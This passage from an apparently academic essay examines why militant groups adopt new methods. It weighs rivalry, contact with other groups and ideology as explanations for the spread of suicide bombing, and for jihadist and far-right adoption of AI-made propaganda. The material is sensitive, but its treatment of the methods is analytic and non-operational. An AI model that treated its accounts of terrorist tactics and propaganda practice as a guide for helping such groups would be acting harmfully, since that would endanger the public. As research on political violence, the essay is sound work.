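Gilli and Gilli (2014), in *The spread of military innovations*, reanalysed the same case and concluded that it did not support adoption capacity theory. Their most damaging objection is that Horowitz counted every group's age up to 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year scored 23, though it never had time to become bureaucratic. The score therefore measures when a group was founded. Recently founded groups formed when suicide bombing was already common, and some may have formed in order to use it. Of the 41 adopters, 18 were founded after September 11, 2001.

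Gilli and Gilli also objected to using age as a stand-in for flexibility. The business research behind the theory deals largely with size, and Horowitz had suggested in a footnote that large groups might be slower to adopt a disruptive method, but he lacked the data to check. When Gilli and Gilli sorted groups into four sizes, from under a hundred members to over ten thousand, they found that larger size either made no difference or made adoption more likely.

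Their last objection, and the one most relevant to rivalry, is that Horowitz's data cannot distinguish groups that were unable to adopt a new method from groups that did not want to. He assumed that every terrorist group has some interest in an effective new method because every group lives under threat. That assumption implies that any group that did not adopt the method was unable to.

Gilli and Gilli proposed that groups want suicide bombing when ordinary attacks stop working against a strong enemy. They measured the enemy's strength by its number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers, and found that groups facing more mechanised armies were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. The result held when they controlled for the enemy country's wealth and type of government, and when they used figures from 1981, before suicide bombing could have influenced how many armoured vehicles armies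 bought. When the model included the enemy's strength, the effect of a group's age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine versions.

Horowitz replied in January 2015, and *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015) quotes and answers him. He said that size was irrelevant to his theory, which predicted above all that groups founded before 1981 would adopt suicide bombing less often than later ones. He reran his tests with a new measure of age and without groups that had ended before 1987. He also doubted that armoured vehicles have much bearing on suicide bombing, since most attacks hit fixed places such as bases and police stations, and Hamas had bombed buses. Gilli and Gilli answered that 64.5 percent of suicide attacks struck security targets and 12.2 percent political ones, which are usually well guarded, and that a country that protects its patrols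 probably protects its bases too.

The critics are right about age. Comparing groups founded before and after 1981 can't show whether the later groups adopted suicide bombing because they were more flexible or because the method was already familiar when they formed. Horowitz's strongest counter-evidence is a list of each adopter's age when it began suicide bombing, which shows mostly young groups even in the early years. But most terrorist groups are young at any given time, so the list would need to be compared with the ages of groups that did not adopt the method in the same years. Also, 27 of the 40 first uses on the list date from 2002 or later.

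The strong-enemy explanation also has weaknesses. A queue of police recruits counts as a security target but is hardly well guarded, so three quarters is probably too high a figure for attacks on hard targets. Armoured vehicles are also only a loose proxy for the defences a bomber faces at a target. But the exchange does not weaken the evidence that al-Qaeda and other groups learned from earlier users of suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli did not dispute the effect of contacts between groups, and they credit Horowitz with testing it.

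### Culture and ideology

Violent groups may adopt suicide bombing more easily in some societies than in others. Braun and Genkin (2014), in *Cultural Resonance and the Diffusion of Suicide Bombings*, argue that in collectivist societies, where the culture puts the group before the individual, violent groups find volunteers more easily and meet less public disgust at the sacrifice. They drew on case studies, surveys and experiments. Their event history analysis, which follows groups over time and estimates when they adopt the method, also found a strong correlation between collectivism and adoption.

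Culture may help explain why neither the Provisional IRA nor ETA adopted suicide bombing, although self-sacrifice for the group was familiar in Northern Ireland, where ten republican prisoners starved themselves to death in 1981 and huge crowds attended their funerals. But culture changes too slowly to explain when groups adopted the tactic. Palestinian society was presumably no more collectivist in 1993 than in 1983, yet Hamas and Islamic Jihad began suicide bombing in 1993.

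Moghadam explains the spread of suicide bombing mainly by ideology, at least for the period after 2000. He attributes its worldwide spread to al-Qaeda's shift to targets around the world and to the growing appeal of Salafi jihadism, the militant doctrine that guides the group. Abdullah Azzam, bin Laden's mentor, had made dying for the cause an ideal among the foreign volunteers who went to Afghanistan in the 1980s, and many of them later took that ideal home or to other countries. Al-Qaeda's training camps then taught it systematically. This explains how suicide bombing reached countries with no history of it and no foreign occupier, such as Morocco and Bangladesh.

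Moghadam's evidence is weakest for Iraq, where the most attacks took place. Salafi jihadist groups claimed 208 of the 1,020 attacks there and nationalist groups claimed 11, while the perpetrators of nearly 800 remain unknown. Moghadam attributes most of those to jihadists, which is plausible but rests on anecdotal accounts. Ideology also cannot explain how the spread began, because the Tamil Tigers had no religious doctrine. It is also hard to separate the effects of belief and contact statistically, because 69 of the 75 religious groups in the data that Horowitz used were Islamic, and these were often the same groups that knew and trained one another.

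Moghadam doubts that rivalry had much to do with this later wave. The outbidding explanation depends on groups wanting the approval of the people around them, and bombers in Iraq were killing Iraqis. His objection applies to competition for local support, but it is weaker if groups compete for donors and recruits abroad, as Farrell argued of jihadist groups in general, because a bombing that horrifies people in Baghdad may still impress sympathisers elsewhere.

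### Amal and Hezbollah

Amal was the main Shiite militia in Lebanon when its more radical members left in 1982 and helped form Hezbollah. The two groups then competed for support from the same community. Amal also carried out suicide attacks, and Moghadam, citing work by the historian Martin Kramer, accepts outbidding as a plausible reason.

Rivalry could explain why Amal took up suicide bombing. Hezbollah, its own offshoot, had become famous for its attacks on Israeli and Western forces, and Amal risked looking timid by comparison. But the two groups also shared veterans, neighbourhoods and an enemy, so Amal could have learned the method from people it had known for years and used it because it worked against the Israeli army. Moghadam counts 22 suicide attacks in 1985 and no more than 7 in any other year before 1994. Most of the 22 were presumably in Lebanon. Competition between militias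 could have produced this peak, but so could a push against Israeli troops, who were withdrawing to the south of the country that year.

Hezbollah's later behaviour fits the military explanation better. Open fighting between Amal and Hezbollah broke out in 1988, so their rivalry was at its worst towards the end of the decade, when Hezbollah gave up suicide bombing. Rivalry may have helped lead Amal to adopt the tactic, but it did not keep Hezbollah using it.

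### Fatah and Hamas after 2000

Bloom based her argument on the Second Intifada. She wrote that with every major suicide attack since November 2000, support for such attacks had grown and support for the Palestinian Authority, which Fatah ran, had fallen. She added that the groups carrying them out became more popular.

The order of events supports her argument. Islamist groups began the suicide bombings, and the secular groups followed, the PFLP after about twelve months and Fatah's affiliate after about fifteen. Public opinion had shifted sharply in the meantime. Support for Fatah fell from 37 percent in July 2000 to 29 percent a year later, while support for Hamas rose from 10 to 17 percent. Support for suicide bombing rose from 26 percent in March 1999 to 66 percent in December 2000.

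Brym and Araj (2008), in *Palestinian Suicide Bombing Revisited*, rechecked the opinion polls Bloom had used and corrected six errors in how she had recorded them. In the worst error, she had recorded 85 percent support for suicide bombing in September 2001, when the poll had measured support for other military operations. They then compared each poll with the number of suicide bombings in the month before it.

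| Compared | Correlation | Number of polls |
|---|---|---|
| Bombings by all groups, and support for suicide bombing | 0.52 | 11 |
| Bombings by all groups, and support for Fatah | −0.03 | 13 |
| Bombings by Fatah's affiliate, and support for Fatah | 0.02 | 13 |
| Bombings by Hamas, and support for Hamas | −0.12 | 13 |
| Support for suicide bombing, and support for Fatah | 0.96 | 4 |

Brym and Araj concluded that there was no link between bombing and popularity. With so few polls, they were unlikely to detect any but a strong link. A correlation from 13 polls has to reach about 0.48 to pass the test they used, and one from 11 polls about 0.52, so the correlation in the first row fell just short. They also accepted the last row, which rests on four polls, as evidence for their own view that the conflict with Israel was drawing Palestinians together. There are enough polls to show that Bloom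 overstated her case, but too few to show that she was wrong.

Their argument from the three turning points is stronger. Each time a new kind of group took up the method, Israel had just hit it or its community hard. Islamic Jihad carried out its first bombing of the uprising on October 26, 2000, after weeks in which Israeli forces had killed many Palestinians. It named the cell responsible after al-Aqsa Mosque, where the killing had started. Israel assassinated the head of the PFLP on August 27, 2001. On October 17, the PFLP killed an Israeli minister and carried out its first suicide bombing, and said both were revenge. On January 14, 2002, Israel killed Raed al-Karmi, a popular commander in Fatah's affiliate. His comrades told a reporter the next day that they would still avoid suicide attacks, but they carried out their first on January 27.

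Brym and Araj also found cooperation between groups where outbidding theory predicts competition. By their count, 8 percent of suicide and guerrilla attacks between September 2000 and July 2005 involved people from more than one organisation, and more attacks must have involved shared logistics. Other researchers had mapped four networks behind suicide attacks. The one active in 1996 consisted only of Hamas members, while the three from the Second Intifada had members from more than one group.

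They also point out that Hamas kept growing more popular after it had largely stopped its attacks, and won the January 2006 election, while Islamic Jihad kept bombing and won no seats. The comparison is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Islamic Jihad boycotted that election.

In a later study with far more data, *Can Militants Use Violence to Win Public Support?*, Jaeger, Klor and colleagues (2015) used fifteen surveys with 17,406 respondents from 2001 to 2006. They matched the answers to Israeli deaths by the group responsible and the district the attack came from, so they could compare districts as well as dates. They included attacks of every kind. Hamas and Fatah each gained a little support after their own deadly attacks, though only Hamas's gain was statistically significant. Islamic Jihad lost support after its attacks.

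Hamas and Fatah did not gain supporters from each other. Hamas drew them from Islamic Jihad and from people who had supported no group, while Fatah drew mainly from the smaller secular groups. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that Fatah took up suicide bombing because it was losing followers to Hamas. Competition among the secular groups fits better, since the PFLP had started three months before Fatah's affiliate did. But one case cannot prove this, and the killing of al-Karmi, only two weeks before the decision, may also explain it.

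Rivalry may also have mattered more in some years than in others. Clauset and colleagues (2010) found that competition between the Palestinian groups affected their behaviour, but that the relationship changed over time. It also changed over time in Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's model.

Repression does not fully explain why Fatah adopted suicide bombing either. Israel had been assassinating Palestinian commanders, including Fatah's, since November 2000, and for over a year Fatah's fighters responded with guns. By January 2002 they could also see that suicide bombing had become popular and that other groups, including a secular one, were using it. The killing of al-Karmi probably determined the week Fatah began, while the other groups' behaviour had made suicide bombing an option it could consider. We cannot tell more exactly from the evidence how much each factor mattered.

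### The Tamil Tigers without rivals

In the mid-1980s several armed groups claimed to fight for the Tamils of Sri Lanka. In May 1986 one of them, the Tigers, massacred a rival group, the Tamil Eelam Liberation Organization, and killed its leader. Moghadam writes that the Tigers had eliminated all their other rivals too by the time they began suicide bombing in 1987.

Outbidding would predict that the Tigers used suicide bombing before 1986, when they had the most reason to impress other groups' supporters. The Beirut bombings were already famous, but the Tigers did not use the method then. Bloom does not claim that outbidding explains their decision to adopt it. Her interviews and polls found almost no support among Tamils for attacks on civilians, yet the Tigers continued them.

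The strength of the Tigers' enemy explains their use of suicide bombing better than competition with rival groups does. They mostly used suicide bombers against targets they could not otherwise destroy, as another army might use missiles. The group was also young, and some members had trained with groups in the Middle East and North Africa in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Competition could still have played a part if, as Conrad and Spaniel suggest, a dominant group uses violence to stop new rivals from forming, but I know of no evidence that the Tigers chose suicide bombing for that reason.

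### Rivals and teachers

Setting the cases side by side separates the influence of a teacher from the influence of a rival.

| Group | Source of know-how | Close rival at the time | Suicide bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amal | Shared origins with Hezbollah | Hezbollah | Adopted after Hezbollah |
| Tamil Tigers | Earlier training in the Middle East, the Beirut example | Already eliminated | Adopted in 1987 |
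| Hamas | Probably training with Hezbollah | Fatah | Adopted in 1993 |
| Al-Qaeda | Training with Hezbollah | No clear one | Adopted in 1998 |
| Fatah | Contact with Hamas and Islamic Jihad members | Hamas, smaller secular groups | Adopted in 2002 |
| Provisional IRA | No known teacher | Official IRA, later Real IRA | Never adopted |

Rivalry was neither necessary nor sufficient for a group to adopt suicide bombing. The Tamil Tigers and al-Qaeda adopted it without rivalry, and rivalry in Northern Ireland did not lead to it. Every adopter in the table had a group it could learn from, and the one group that never adopted had no known teacher. Six hand-picked cases are weak evidence by themselves, but they are consistent with the wider pattern that Horowitz found in groups' contacts.

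In the adoption rule from the last section, a group that teaches another lowers the learner's fixed cost F and chance of failure p, while a rival changes the gain G and the loss L. A group that cannot work out how to recruit and prepare attackers will not adopt suicide bombing, however strong the rivalry. Once it can, its rivals' behaviour may lead it to adopt, or to adopt sooner, as may a killing by the state or a target that no other method can reach.

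Fatah shows how hard it is to tell whether a group was unable or unwilling to adopt suicide bombing. Horowitz treats its long delay as a sign that an old organisation could not change. But in 2002, the first year its affiliate used the method, the affiliate took part in 45 percent of the suicide bombings recorded by Brym and Araj, more than Hamas or any other group. A group that lacks the ability to use a method does not usually become its most frequent user within a year. Either Fatah had been unwilling for years, or creating a new brigade with fewer senior people to object had removed the obstacle. In both cases something other than skill determined when it adopted the method, and competition is one possible explanation.

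None of these studies of suicide bombing compares adoption rates between similar groups with and without a close rival, though the event history method that Braun and Genkin used to study culture would allow it.

Rivalry may also have spread suicide bombing indirectly. In the 1990s the Egyptian group al-Jihad, led by Ayman al-Zawahiri, competed with a larger Islamist organisation, al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya. Former jihadists told the scholar Fawaz Gerges that al-Jihad preferred exceptionally deadly attacks to set itself apart, and that al-Zawahiri's advocacy of suicide bombing strongly influenced bin Laden. If they are right, this rivalry helped bring the method into al-Qaeda, which then passed it on to groups that had no part in the rivalry.

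## Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State online, from magazines to AI propaganda

Few groups could teach others how to run a suicide bombing campaign, but anyone can download a magazine and study how its editors made it. Because propaganda is easy to copy, rivalry should speed up the adoption of new methods there if it does so anywhere.

### Magazines before and after the split

Jihadists published in English long before al-Qaeda and the Islamic State fell out. Ingram (2026), in *Voice of Khurasan*, traces the practice to the *Afghan Jehad Quarterly*, which sought money and recruits for the war against the Soviet Union in the 1980s. In the 1990s an Australian magazine, *Nida'ul Islam*, interviewed bin Laden. Most later magazines were modelled on *Inspire*, which al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch, AQAP, launched in 2010. Two Americans, Samir Khan and the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki, shaped it. Khan, who had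 already edited a similar magazine, gave it a polished layout, and al-Awlaki gave it the tone of a friendly older brother. *Inspire* mixed war news, history and eulogies with instructions for readers who wanted to carry out attacks alone.

Rivalry with the Islamic State cannot explain *Inspire*, which AQAP launched before the two movements split in 2014. Ingram points out that AQAP was becoming al-Qaeda's dominant branch while American operations were driving the central leadership underground. AQAP also had two propagandists who knew how young Westerners talked, which probably mattered at least as much.

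The Islamic State published four English titles between 2014 and 2017, of which *Dabiq* and *Rumiyah* are the best known. Ingram finds them more formal than *Inspire*, as one would expect from a group that claimed authority over all Muslims. They also came out much faster. *The Other Battle for Hearts and Minds*, a conference paper on *Inspire* and *Dabiq*, counted more than 550 pages in twelve issues of *Inspire* and more than 250 in the first six of *Dabiq*, or about 46 and 42 pages an issue. *Inspire* took almost four years to reach its twelfth issue, while *Dabiq* reached its sixth in about six months.

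The Islamic State borrowed from al-Qaeda while denouncing it. Its magazines had a section on lone attacks, called "Just Terror", much like the one in *Inspire*. Ingram also sees al-Awlaki's influence throughout *Voice of Khurasan* (also spelled *Khorasan*), the English magazine that ISKP started in January 2022. The magazine quotes al-Awlaki at length. He died in 2011, so the Islamic State's editors can claim him without praising a living rival.

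There is less evidence of borrowing in the other direction. Al-Qaeda's central media arm started an English magazine, *Resurgence*, but Ingram counts it among the successors to *Inspire*. AQAP did answer the Islamic State's videos with its own. According to the International Business Times' *Inside The Video Battle For Followers Between ISIS And Al-Qaeda*, AQAP's videos denounced the Islamic State's brutality and presented al-Qaeda as the only real choice for would-be jihadists.

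### Insults and legitimacy

Jihadist web forums took sides soon after the split. By October 2014, according to Jihadica's *A Jihadi Civil War of Words* (2014), forums normally identified with one movement, often openly. Two well-known forums promoted the Islamic State, a third leaned towards it, and at least two others favoured al-Qaeda. The argument continued despite American air strikes in Iraq, which some observers had thought would reunite the two camps.

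The two sides argued mainly about who had the right to lead. The Combating Terrorism Center's *The Crisis Within Jihadism* contrasts the Islamic State's puritanism with al-Qaeda's populism. It considers a film by the Islamic State's Yemeni branch, *Absolved Before Your Lord*, the clearest statement of the differences between them. *Differentiating Al Qaeda and the Islamic State* reports that al-Qaeda's magazines consistently promoted attrition, or wearing down the West until it changes its policies, while the Islamic State's moved from intimidating populations to outbidding other groups. A student thesis, *Comparing Islamic Extremist Media*, concludes that the Islamic State wrote its magazine partly to set itself apart from al-Qaeda.

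In Afghanistan, the Islamic State's propaganda mainly targets the Taliban. Ingram describes civil war among jihadists as the main theme of *Voice of Khurasan*, which has mocked the Taliban for seeking a seat at the United Nations. The Taliban responded to this propaganda by creating Al-Mirsaad, an outlet in four languages that attacks ISKP and shows video testimony from its captured members. Abdul Basit describes this exchange in *Afghanistan-Pakistan's Radical Social Media Ecosystem*, a paper from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

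Rivals can also sabotage each other's media. In 2022 the Taliban's intelligence service infiltrated several ISKP channels on Telegram. ISKP told its followers to move elsewhere, and its output fell sharply before recovering. The Taliban could do this because they now run a government, so the episode is partly an example of state pressure.

### What output and recruitment figures can show

The Islamic State's official output in its best years was large and varied. *Picture Or It Didn't Happen* examined one week of it and found far more material, on a wider range of subjects, than news coverage suggested. Execution videos were a small fraction, far outnumbered by releases on subjects such as military affairs and governance. The Islamic State made much of this material to govern and reassure people in its own territory, an audience that al-Qaeda was not competing for on the same scale, so total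 output is a poor measure of how hard the Islamic State was trying to beat al-Qaeda.

Output later fell even though the rivalry continued. A Washington Institute analysis, written as the Islamic State was losing towns in Syria and Iraq, suggested that air strikes on its media workers or the loss of territory had caused the decline. It said most of the group's provincial videos had also become worse. *Voice of Khurasan* declined too, from 19 issues in 2022 to 12 in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Ingram attributes the collapse to arrests, including that of ISKP's spokesman in May 2025, and to police operations against the websites that translated and distributed its material. ISKP's feud with the Taliban continued, so if rivalry encouraged it to publish more, the effect was much weaker than that of the arrests.

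By contrast, the Pakistani Taliban, another rival of ISKP, increased their video output. According to RSIS, they made about 65 videos between 2007 and 2013 and more than 64 in the two years or so after the Afghan Taliban took power in 2021. Basit attributes the increase to mergers with some 40 smaller factions, lessons from earlier defeats, a more centralised structure and a safe place to work in Afghanistan. One merger brought in a propagandist from al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, who now runs the Pakistani Taliban's media. He took his skills with him to the new organisation, as a trainer in suicide bombing might.

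*Shifts in the Visual Media Campaigns of AQAP and ISIS* is the most direct test of whether one side's media react to the other's. It compared 1,882 images connected with authority in AQAP's newsletter *al-Masra* and the Islamic State's *al-Naba*, using three issues before and three after each attack. Attacks that killed many people were associated with changes in the images of both the attacking group and its competitor, but heavy press coverage of an attack was not. This is consistent with each side watching the other. However, a newsletter's pictures change for many reasons, and a shift within three issues could just as easily reflect events in Yemen as a response to the rival.

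None of these figures measures recruitment. The International Business Times credited the Islamic State's violent videos with attracting tens of thousands of fighters from more than 80 countries. A very large number of foreigners did join, but the Islamic State, unlike al-Qaeda, also had a caliphate they could travel to. Nobody has separated the effect of the videos from the effect of the caliphate. Ingram leaves the question of whether *Voice of Khurasan* changes its readers' behaviour to another study.

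The evidence on AI propaganda is no better. Broekaert and Clarke find little sign that it has increased the audience, recruitment or the number of people who turn to violence, though they warn that even a handful of extra recruits could be deadly. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found no clear surge in terrorist material online and little evidence that AI-made propaganda influenced people more than other kinds. In CTC Sentinel (2026), Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin accept that AI can make some terrorist activities more efficient but see limited evidence that it changes the nature of terrorism. If propagandists also cannot tell whether AI wins recruits, they must judge a rival's AI video by how it looks and how many people talk about it.

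### Supporters experiment, then officials approve

Broekaert and Clarke find that the Islamic State's official media often wrote up uses of earlier technologies as doctrine after fighters or supporters had already made them work. The movement's theology makes this easier. Salafi-jihadists usually treat technology as morally neutral, whoever invented it, so a young supporter can try a new tool without asking permission first.

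The record of AI mostly follows this order.

| Date | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Individual supporters | Added AI-made images to their messages |
| August 2023 | Qimam, an unofficial outlet | Published advice on using ChatGPT safely |
| March 2024 | Hisad, a supporter who makes videos | Began posting news bulletins with an AI newsreader |
| May to June 2024 | Khurasan TV, apparently independent of ISKP's media | Released at least eight AI newscasts of ISKP attacks |
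| April 2025 | Qimam | Shared a guide to AI tools and their risks |
| June 2025 | Al-Azaim, ISKP's media arm | Called AI a personal religious duty, then withdrew the label |

The early images borrowed the meme style of the extreme right. Broekaert and Clarke describe young supporters who had already adopted this style, a look the two writers call "Alt-Jihad", and for whom AI images were an obvious next step. Jihadists and neo-Nazis are not rivals, so competition between them did not spread the style.

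The AI-generated newsreaders drew more attention. On March 22, 2024, gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall outside Moscow, an attack the Islamic State claimed. Four days later, Hisad began posting news bulletins read by an AI-generated presenter on a chat server that supporters run. In May, Khurasan TV also used an AI-generated presenter to announce, in Pashto, an attack that had killed three Spanish tourists in Afghanistan's Bamyan province. The makers needed little more than a script and a free download. Investigators matched Khurasan TV's presenters to stock characters in a commercial video program, according to *ISKP*, a 2024 report by Afghan Witness, a project that monitors Afghanistan.

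Researchers disagree about who was behind the May bulletins. GNET and Wells attribute them to ISKP. Broekaert and Clarke attribute them to a supporter, and Afghan Witness found no public link between Khurasan TV and ISKP's own outlets. The first account implies that ISKP had adopted AI video by mid-2024, while the second makes the bulletins an amateur experiment that the group tolerated. The second seems better supported, because Afghan Witness traced the videos to an invitation-only channel and found that ISKP's propaganda channels had hardly shared them.

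Hisad's videos started an argument about religious law. Some users objected to the animation of human beings because a respected collection of the Prophet's sayings forbids making images of living things. Others held that synthetic voices should not read out the Quran or the Islamic State's news, because the software learns to speak from recordings of real people, some of them presumably unbelievers. They also recalled that another media group's animated series had disappeared from the movement's archives after three episodes, though Afghan Witness could not confirm why.

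Blurring the presenter's face did not satisfy the critics. They suggested that Hisad read the news himself over an animation of the Islamic State's flag, but he went on posting AI newscasts. The dispute began among the Islamic State's own followers, without any mockery from rivals. The movement's official media does not seem to have ruled on the question, so a determined supporter could ignore the critics.

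In 2024 ICSVE saw these events as a pivotal shift in the Islamic State's use of media, while Afghan Witness expected a passing trend among younger supporters that established outlets might never take up. Afghan Witness was closer to the truth about newsreaders. Wells reported in September 2025 that the format had not become established and that supporters still relied on ordinary video and images. But Afghan Witness underestimated the established outlets' interest in AI in general, as the events of June 2025 showed.

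The official media may also have been using AI before they recommended it. Broekaert and Clarke ran Islamic State texts through software that detects AI writing, and the results suggest that official outlets had used AI for translation, though such software makes mistakes. Some illustrations in *Voice of Khurasan* also look AI-made, but Broekaert and Clarke do not regard the matter as settled. The sources conflict on whether ISKP was training propagandists to use AI in 2023. Broekaert and Clarke mention only classes in content design and expect future ones to include AI.

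### The ruling of June 2025

ISKP's first official guidance on AI appeared in *Light of Darkness*, a technology bulletin inside *Voice of Khurasan*. Nunez-Guerra (2025) read the bulletin's first seven issues, published from July 2023 to June 2025. Most deal with online security and with keeping propaganda from being removed. According to Tech Against Terrorism, a group that helps technology companies deal with terrorist material, the bulletin was one way ISKP's media network prepared for disruption of its channels. Pressure from companies and police therefore led ISKP to create the bulletin in which it later endorsed AI.

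The seventh bulletin came out in the magazine's 46th issue, which the Counter Extremism Project's *Afghanistan Content Report* (2025) dates to June 13, 2025. The issue was the first in three months and the shortest in almost two years, but the bulletin was the longest yet, at 17 pages, and the editors moved it from the back of the magazine to the front.

It opened with people killed by what it said were AI-guided Israeli weapons in Gaza, then said that Muslims who did not understand AI were exposed to surveillance, deception and attack. It compared how several popular chatbots handle personal data and suggested uses such as translation, persuasive writing and analysing the other side's messages, but warned against relying on AI too much. Broekaert and Clarke found the advice amateurish and many of the suggestions banal, such as asking a chatbot for ideas for a religiously acceptable business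 like modest fashion. Their detection software classed one of the most urgent passages as entirely AI-written.

The controversial part of the bulletin was the term *fard al-ayn*. In Islamic law, this is a duty that every believer must perform in person, such as daily prayer, rather than one that the community satisfies if enough of its members perform it, such as funeral prayers. In an analysis carried by Asia Times, Sara Harmouch points out that jihadist writers often classify defensive jihad as *fard al-ayn*. Taken literally, the bulletin meant that a Muslim who neglected AI was failing in a personal obligation. A claim that some members of the community ought to learn AI would have been much easier to defend.

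Soon after the issue appeared, ISKP's media arm, Al-Azaim, said in a short notice that the bulletin had applied the term by mistake, but it left the rest of the article in circulation. The correction seems to have spread less widely than the claim, since Nunez-Guerra's October 2025 article describes the duty without mentioning the correction.

Broekaert and Clarke's only source for the claim that ridicule from other jihadists caused the retraction is *Jihadists and AI*, an episode of the BBC World Service programme The Global Jigsaw broadcast on October 29, 2025. The programme's published summary mentions deep divisions in jihadist circles over AI and a fear that it could damage the groups' image, but not the ruling or who mocked it. Harmouch says only that the withdrawal "reportedly" followed ridicule from other jihadist groups. None of these accounts identifies a group that mocked ISKP,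 quotes what it wrote or gives a date. The explanation is second-hand, and in the one first-hand document, its own notice, Al-Azaim said only that the label was a mistake.

The explanation is plausible, because ISKP's rivals had good reason to mock a group that put chatbots on a level with prayer, but there are other plausible explanations. Islamic State supporters had argued over AI since the newsreaders appeared, so the complaint could have come from within the movement. Basit noted that the Islamic State had never officially recognised or disowned Al-Azaim, and the central leadership might well have objected to such an outlet declaring a duty for every Muslim. Pakistani officials had also arrested ISKP's spokesman, a senior figure at Al-Azaim, the month before, so the issue may have gone out with less supervision than usual. These last two explanations are inferred from the circumstances,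 and nobody has reported direct evidence for them.

If ridicule caused the withdrawal, supporters of al-Qaeda, the Taliban or the Pakistani Taliban should have mocked the ruling in posts between the issue and the notice, a period of days. Researchers may still be able to find those posts in archived chat channels. A complaint from the Islamic State's leadership would probably have been private and left much less evidence.

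Whatever caused the retraction, ISKP did not become cautious about AI again. Ingram found no further issue of *Voice of Khurasan* in 2025, but Broekaert and Clarke report that the next issue also carried a bulletin devoted to AI. In February 2026 Newser's *ISIS Offshoot Wants Members to 'Responsibly' Tap Into AI* (2026) reported that one issue compared AI to fire, which can light a home or burn it down. Small Wars Journal summarised experts' view that ISKP had moved from scepticism about new technology to endorsing AI. The editors of *Voice of Khurasan* now asked followers to use AI responsibly, a position that rivals would find harder to mock.

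### Al-Qaeda's slower approach

Harmouch compared guides, propaganda and strategic writing from both movements, along with documented uses of AI by their branches, media outlets and supporters, and found much overlap in practice. Outlets supporting al-Qaeda were circulating images that were probably AI-made as early as 2023, the same year as the Islamic State's supporters. Besides the 2024 chatbot guide, al-Qaeda's networks have promoted chatbot workshops. The United Nations reported in July 2025 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali branch, was translating its messages with AI. Fortune reported that American lawmakers were told at a hearing that both movements had held workshops to teach supporters to use AI.

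The two sides also share many worries. HumAngle's *Jihadists Warn Members To Beware Online 'Deepfakes'* describes a message telling al-Qaeda followers that new technology could fake a person's voice. A Telegram bot forwarded it to members of Ansaru, the Nigerian faction that left Boko Haram. People on al-Qaeda-linked channels have argued about using AI for religious research, and some wrote that relying on it showed ignorance and weak religious knowledge.

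Harmouch finds that the main concerns in the Islamic State material she reviewed are how to use AI, how to guard against it and how to avoid falling behind, while parts of al-Qaeda's following also ask whether AI changes the nature of war. Her main example is the Anaziat Foundation, a pro-al-Qaeda outlet. In 2025 it published six consecutive instalments of a series on the jurisprudence of war, made up of Arabic translations of Western strategic writing. One text was about AI and the future of war, another was about whether strategists should take the philosophy of AI seriously, and two covered the debate over whether AI could alter war's nature. The series then turned to criticism of cyberwar and of the belief that better technology wins.

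The series does not reject AI. Harmouch sees AI as a test of al-Qaeda's long-standing bet that patience and political will can outlast an enemy with better weapons. Al-Qaeda survived drones and mass surveillance by dispersing, accepting losses and waiting. The Islamic State had a caliphate to hold and show off, so it rewarded people who produced quick, visible results. She argues that these habits may influence which AI tools each movement adopts next and how it uses them.

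### Culture or rivalry

If organisational culture explains al-Qaeda's slower approach, the two movements should have differed before they became rivals, and al-Qaeda's branches should be slower whether or not the Islamic State is nearby. Some evidence fits this explanation. Al-Qaeda's magazines consistently promoted attrition, and the restraint that helped it avoid an escalating contest with the Islamic State began before the split.

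*Inspire* fits poorly with the explanation that al-Qaeda's culture made it slow with media. In 2010 al-Qaeda's branch AQAP produced the most innovative propaganda in the jihadist movement, with a style and format that others copied for fifteen years. The presence of Khan and al-Awlaki explains AQAP's early lead better. Younger recruits may likewise explain the Islamic State's later lead, since CSIS reports that younger members drove many of its efforts to adapt new technology. A movement with fewer young supporters online would look slow even if its leaders were keen to use new technology.

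Rivalry could also explain the difference Harmouch describes. A group whose competitor is loud and fast may gain by looking serious, much as AQAP gained by not bombing mosques, and translating Western strategists suits that image. But the series came from a single outlet that supports al-Qaeda and may not take orders from it, and none of the passages Harmouch quotes describe the translations as a response to the Islamic State. Harmouch's article does not compare al-Qaeda branches that face a strong local Islamic State rival with those that do not, so the evidence does not yet show whether culture or rivalry explains the difference.

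According to Wells, terrorist groups have generally been slower to adopt AI than organised criminals, and he uses the comparison to test the usual explanations. Lack of money or skill is a weak explanation because many AI tools are free and easy to use. Moderation by technology companies is also a weak one, since companies that fail to remove ordinary propaganda are unlikely to be blocking only the AI-made kind. Age and hierarchy need not prevent adoption, since old, hierarchical criminal organisations have used AI successfully. The remaining explanations are ideology and the possibility that AI has not helped terrorists enough to be worth the effort.

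Criminals also get quicker feedback. A fraudster who tries a cloned voice learns within a day whether it made money, and competitors soon hear of it, whereas a propagandist who tries an AI newsreader may never know whether it recruited anyone, which leaves him and his rivals little success to copy. Wells wrote before Juelich published her interviews with former members of Boko Haram, who described commanders using AI regularly and in secret, so his conclusion is more reliable for propaganda than for these groups' activities as a whole.

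### Far-right networks

Much far-right activity online has no organisation that could approve or forbid a new tool. Individuals run accounts and compete for followers, shares and admiration, and they can see within hours how a rival's post has done. Many of the people and parties in the following figures operate legally and do not belong to violent groups, but their behaviour shows what happens when people compete for status without an editor or cleric supervising them.

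Under the adoption rule, such a person has little to lose, because they can delete a failed AI image and post another, whereas ISKP had to publish a retraction. Rivalry should therefore encourage AI use more among such people than among organised groups.

Ideology should have slowed the extreme right's adoption of AI. Broekaert and Clarke cite a comparison of extremist movements which found that the extreme right, unlike Salafi-jihadists, distrusts technology companies. In October 2023 GNET reported that the British far right was mostly hostile to generative AI. Only one of the posts its researcher studied recommended the technology, as a way for members to bond by making images together. The rest mocked AI or described it as part of a conspiracy.

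A year and a half later, the same circles were posting AI images regularly. In *Exploiting the Algorithm*, Sibley and Bowes examined seven British extreme-right groups and activists on the social network X. X made its chatbot Grok, which also produces images, free to users in Britain in December 2024, and a well-known activist was soon asking followers for Grok images that promoted sending migrants home. The timing suggests that AI images spread more because people had a free tool in an app they already used than because groups were competing, although competition may have affected who used the tool most.

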